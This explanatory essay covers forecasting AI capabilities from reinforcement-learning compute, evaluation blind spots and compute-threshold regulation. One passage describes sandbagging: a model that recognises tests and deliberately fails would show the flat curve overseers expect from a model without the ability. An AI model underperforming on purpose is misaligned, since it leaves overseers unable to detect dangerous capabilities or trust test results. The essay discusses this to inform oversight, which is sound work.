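After learning to predict text, most leading models go through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt problems and training favours whatever earned a high score. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted the results with an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B).

Here R is the success rate after C units of compute, R₀ is the starting rate, A is the ceiling, M is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

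The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of processor time in a training run and extended it to 100,000 hours, where it closely matched the results. For a larger model, they fitted it to the first 16,000 hours and extended it to 45,000. They repeated a smaller run three times and estimated a margin of error of about 2 percentage points on the curve's ceiling.

The ceiling depends heavily on the training method. In one comparison, computing the model's last step at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent. Methods that looked better early in training sometimes finished lower, so a developer who chose a method based on a short trial could end up with the worse system.

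Predicting the result of doubling a run's length is a modest forecast, because performance has little room to depart from its trend over one doubling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds forecasts reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics, but less so in coding and planning. It also reports that performance usually levels off only late in training, beyond most researchers' budgets. Before then, a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits almost as well as the S-shaped curve.

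Overseers can therefore learn very little about the ceiling from early results. For example, suppose two curves start at zero and have B = 1. One has a ceiling of 60 per cent and reaches half of it at 10 units of compute, while the other has a ceiling of 90 per cent and reaches half of it at 15. After one unit they are at 5.5 and 5.6 per cent, and no realistic test could tell them apart. After 100 units they are at 55 and 78 per cent.

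Khatri and colleagues measured success on problems like those in the training set. When they trained with small batches of problems, that score kept rising after results on a separate test had stopped improving. Using a correct forecast of that score to predict the test results would have wrongly suggested further improvement.

### What overseers and agents each know

Developers usually have the best records, including results from smaller models that an agent typically can't see. The agent's estimates are a weak substitute because language models are often overconfident.

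Access to a model's internal calculations also makes a large difference. Jones and colleagues could compute the exact probability of a specific harmful sentence in a single pass through the model, even if it was one in a billion. An outside evaluator who sees only the model's text would need about a billion answers to see a sentence that rare once. The thousandfold forecast for the Delphi models also used the scores a model gives each possible next word, which companies rarely share in full.

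The agent may be better placed than an overseer to estimate the budget. An agent deciding whether to acquire a machine knows roughly what it would use the machine for, while an overseer has to allow for everyone who might use the model. A task with a success rate of 0.1 per cent looks safe if one person tries it once, but a million people trying it once each would succeed about a thousand times.

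All these methods also assume that the model tries as hard in tests as it does elsewhere. If a model recognised tests and deliberately failed nine times out of ten when it could have succeeded, 100 failures would be compatible with a true success rate of almost 30 per cent, rather than 3. If it always failed on purpose, no number of runs would reveal the ability. A model that held back consistently would produce the same smooth, flat curve that an overseer would expect from a model without the ability.

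Further training can bring out a model's hidden abilities, but Jones and colleagues warn that searching this way can miss a behaviour or find one too rare to matter in practice. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) therefore treats test results as a lower bound on what a model can do. It recommends dividing effort between tests close to the current limit of models' abilities and tests for more severe dangers, to avoid a long delay before overseers notice that a model has crossed a threshold.

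Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold can itself be difficult. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), developers define some thresholds so abstractly that test tasks can only be proxies for them. The paper favours tests that show gradual progress over tests that a model either passes or fails.

### Rules that depend on forecasts

Some laws avoid the problem by using training compute as a stand-in for ability. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers can calculate the total before training starts, so such a rule can apply before there is a model to test. The EU law requires developers to notify the authorities once they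 know that a model will exceed the threshold.

A fixed limit on training compute becomes a worse proxy for capability as methods improve. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses an estimate that better algorithms make each unit of training compute 2.8 times as effective every year. At that rate, a developer could use 10²⁵ operations to match a model trained with 10²⁶ about two and a quarter years earlier. Extra compute at run time could shorten that gap.

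Gundlach and colleagues also argue that an advantage in compute makes less and less difference to a model's performance. By their formula, going from 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations lowers a model's error in predicting text by 0.26, but going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ lowers it by only 0.04. They concede that some abilities may appear abruptly even as that error falls smoothly, and that reinforcement learning may not follow the formula at all. A small difference in prediction error is therefore only weak evidence that a model's abilities won't jump.

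Companies' policies rely on testing often enough to catch a new ability early. Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra compute. The Delphi models' scores on the school mathematics problems rose from almost nothing to 26 per cent within a tenfold increase in compute, so a developer testing after every fourfold increase would have had one or two chances to notice. The developer would also need a safety margin, acting while the model's ability was still well below the dangerous level.

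Margins measured in time shrink if progress speeds up. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined internal data from Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. At double the pace, a margin meant to last six months lasts three. METR also judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

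Anthropic's current policy includes a threshold for this kind of acceleration. The threshold applies whether the company observes the acceleration or only expects it, so it can take effect before a jump shows up in any test. In a securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Outsiders have little to check the forecast against, because Anthropic removed from the published assessment most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers speed up.
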